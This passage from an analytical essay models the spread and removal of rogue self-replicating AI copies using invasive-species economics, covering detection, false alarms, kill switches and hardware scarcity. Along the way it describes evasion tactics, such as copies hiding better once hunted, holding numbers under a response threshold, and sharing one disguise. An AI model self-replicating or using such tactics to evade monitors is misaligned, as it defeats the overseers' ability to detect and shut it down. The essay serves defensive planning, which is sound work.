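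Suppose each rogue session passes work to ten others before someone stops it, and the behaviour takes hold in 15 per cent of them. Each session then converts 1.5 others on average, so the outbreak grows. Limiting each session to six handoffs lowers that average to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. A few closely guarded connections between otherwise separate networks could have the same effect as the isthmus in the earlier example.

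This objection defeats both the case for a barrier zone and the usual advice to switch from eradication to containment as the invasion grows. Slowing the spread is still valuable. If patches and restricted connections stretch the doubling time from 7 to 14 days, the invasion grows 4.4-fold in a month instead of 19.5-fold, and the longest tolerable average detection time doubles to 20 days. The results on delay, detection and reinvasion do not depend on geography.

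### An opponent that reacts

Olson and Roy's model has a fixed growth function and a fixed cost of removal. A capable AI system could change both once it noticed that someone was hunting it, for example by spreading faster or hiding better. Animals do this to a limited extent. Goats on Raoul Island, for instance, learned to avoid hunters. A copy of an AI system could also pass on what it learned to all the other copies.

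This weakens the advice to remove each copy as soon as someone finds it. Incomplete removal gains little time anyway. With a 7-day doubling time, a population that loses 90 per cent of its copies recovers in 23 days, and one that loses 99 per cent recovers in 47. If the attempt also warns the survivors, it may do more harm than good.

Suppose there are 100 copies, defenders know where 90 are, and removal costs $1,000 per copy. Removing the 90 now costs $90,000 but alerts the other ten. If defenders instead spend a week secretly locating every copy, the population doubles, and removing all of them at once costs $200,000. Ignoring damage, waiting is cheaper if the warning would make the last ten more than 11 times as expensive to remove. If the population doubles every 30 days instead, that threshold falls to about three times. Defenders therefore have more reason to prepare a coordinated removal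 when the population grows slowly.

If a rogue AI can react to the response, the models still support removing the whole population early, but not removing it piecemeal. The prices in the delay table become less reliable because the doubling time may change during the response. A fixed rule, such as acting only when there are more than 100 copies, would also be risky, since a population could deliberately stay at 99. The case for prevention is less affected because much of prevention happens before there is an opponent to react. However, a person planning a release could look for the least protected route, so prevention may reduce the probability of a release by less than past attacks suggest.

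### The last copies and false alarms

Hidden copies would probably be the most expensive to remove, as the last goats were, but fast growth makes leaving them expensive too. Suppose ten copies remain, they double every week, and defenders can keep the number at ten by finding and removing ten new copies a week at $10,000 each. This costs $5.2 million a year, or $104 million in present value. If eradication were permanent, it would be worth paying up to $10.4 million to remove each of the last ten.

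With one new release a year, eradication saves the holding cost for only about a year, so the most it is worth paying falls to about $500,000 per copy. Whether to finish eradication depends at least as much on the reinvasion rate, λ, as on how hard the search is. If copies come back often, keeping their numbers low may be better than repeatedly chasing the last one, provided a few copies can do only limited damage.

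False alarms further raise the cost of removing the last copies. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a self-copying model, such as large file transfers and unusual use of GPUs, but many of these also appear when companies run AI systems legitimately. Suppose a monitor checks a million servers, catches every rogue copy and wrongly flags one clean server in a thousand, and that shutting down a flagged server costs $5,000 in lost work. With only a few copies left, each check would produce about 1,000 false alarms, costing about $5 million.

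| Rogue copies present | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Shutdown cost per copy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1% | $505,000 |
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.1% | $5m |

The removal cost per copy rises as the population shrinks, even though the monitor never misses a copy, because the number of false alarms stays about the same. The removal cost curve therefore resembles miconia's. A manager can lower the cost by checking each alarm before shutting anything down, but checking takes time. If the population doubles every 7 days, each day of checking adds about 10 per cent to the eventual removal cost. That delay is easy to justify if the flagged system belongs to a hospital, but hard to justify if it is an idle test server.

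Companies are already trying to shorten this step. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI revised its response system after the Hugging Face incident and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios adds that companies are building layers of defences because a strong AI system runs across many computers and has no single plug to pull. Automatic shutdown reduces the damage caused by delay, but it also means that every false alarm takes effect immediately.

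If a shutdown costs S and a correct one averts a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds S/L. A $5,000 shutdown that would avert $1 million of damage is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 0.5 per cent. Disconnecting a large cloud provider for a day might cost $1 billion, and would need a probability above 10 per cent even if it averted $10 billion of damage. Small, reversible steps, such as isolating one server, are therefore worth taking early even when false alarms are common, but drastic steps require much stronger evidence.

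### Logs and scarce hardware

Defenders have an advantage against software that they lack against a weed, because software leaves records. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. Investigators may not get such records from a rogue AI running on stolen machines.

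Records help most if every copy adds a separate chance of discovery. In the search model above, a large population is no easier to find than a small one. Suppose instead that each copy has its own chance of detection, at a rate of η a day, and the population grows at a rate of g a day. Its average size when someone first notices it is then

1 + g/η.

If each copy can be noticed independently, the average population at first detection is finite however fast the population grows. The average detection time no longer has to be under 1.44 doubling times. If a single copy would go unnoticed for 100 days on average, defenders would first notice a population with a 7-day doubling time at an average of about 11 copies, and one with a 3-day doubling time at about 24. The 1.44 threshold returns if all the copies use the same successful disguise, since a monitor that misses one will then miss the rest.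 Even after noticing the population, defenders still have to find the other copies.

Searching for rogue AI is cheaper when suitable hardware is scarce, because fewer machines need checking. Checking 10,000 suitable servers at $100 each would cost $1 million, while checking a billion household devices at the same price would cost $100 billion. Air and colleagues think the shortage of reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. Gan cites research showing that computing power is detectable and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell from outside whether anyone authorised that model.

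The benefit of scarce hardware may not last. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking and GPUs to become more common, and Zhou and Freeman have already run a model on TV boxes. Money spent on monitoring large servers could therefore return a lot now but less each year, as copies gain more places to hide.
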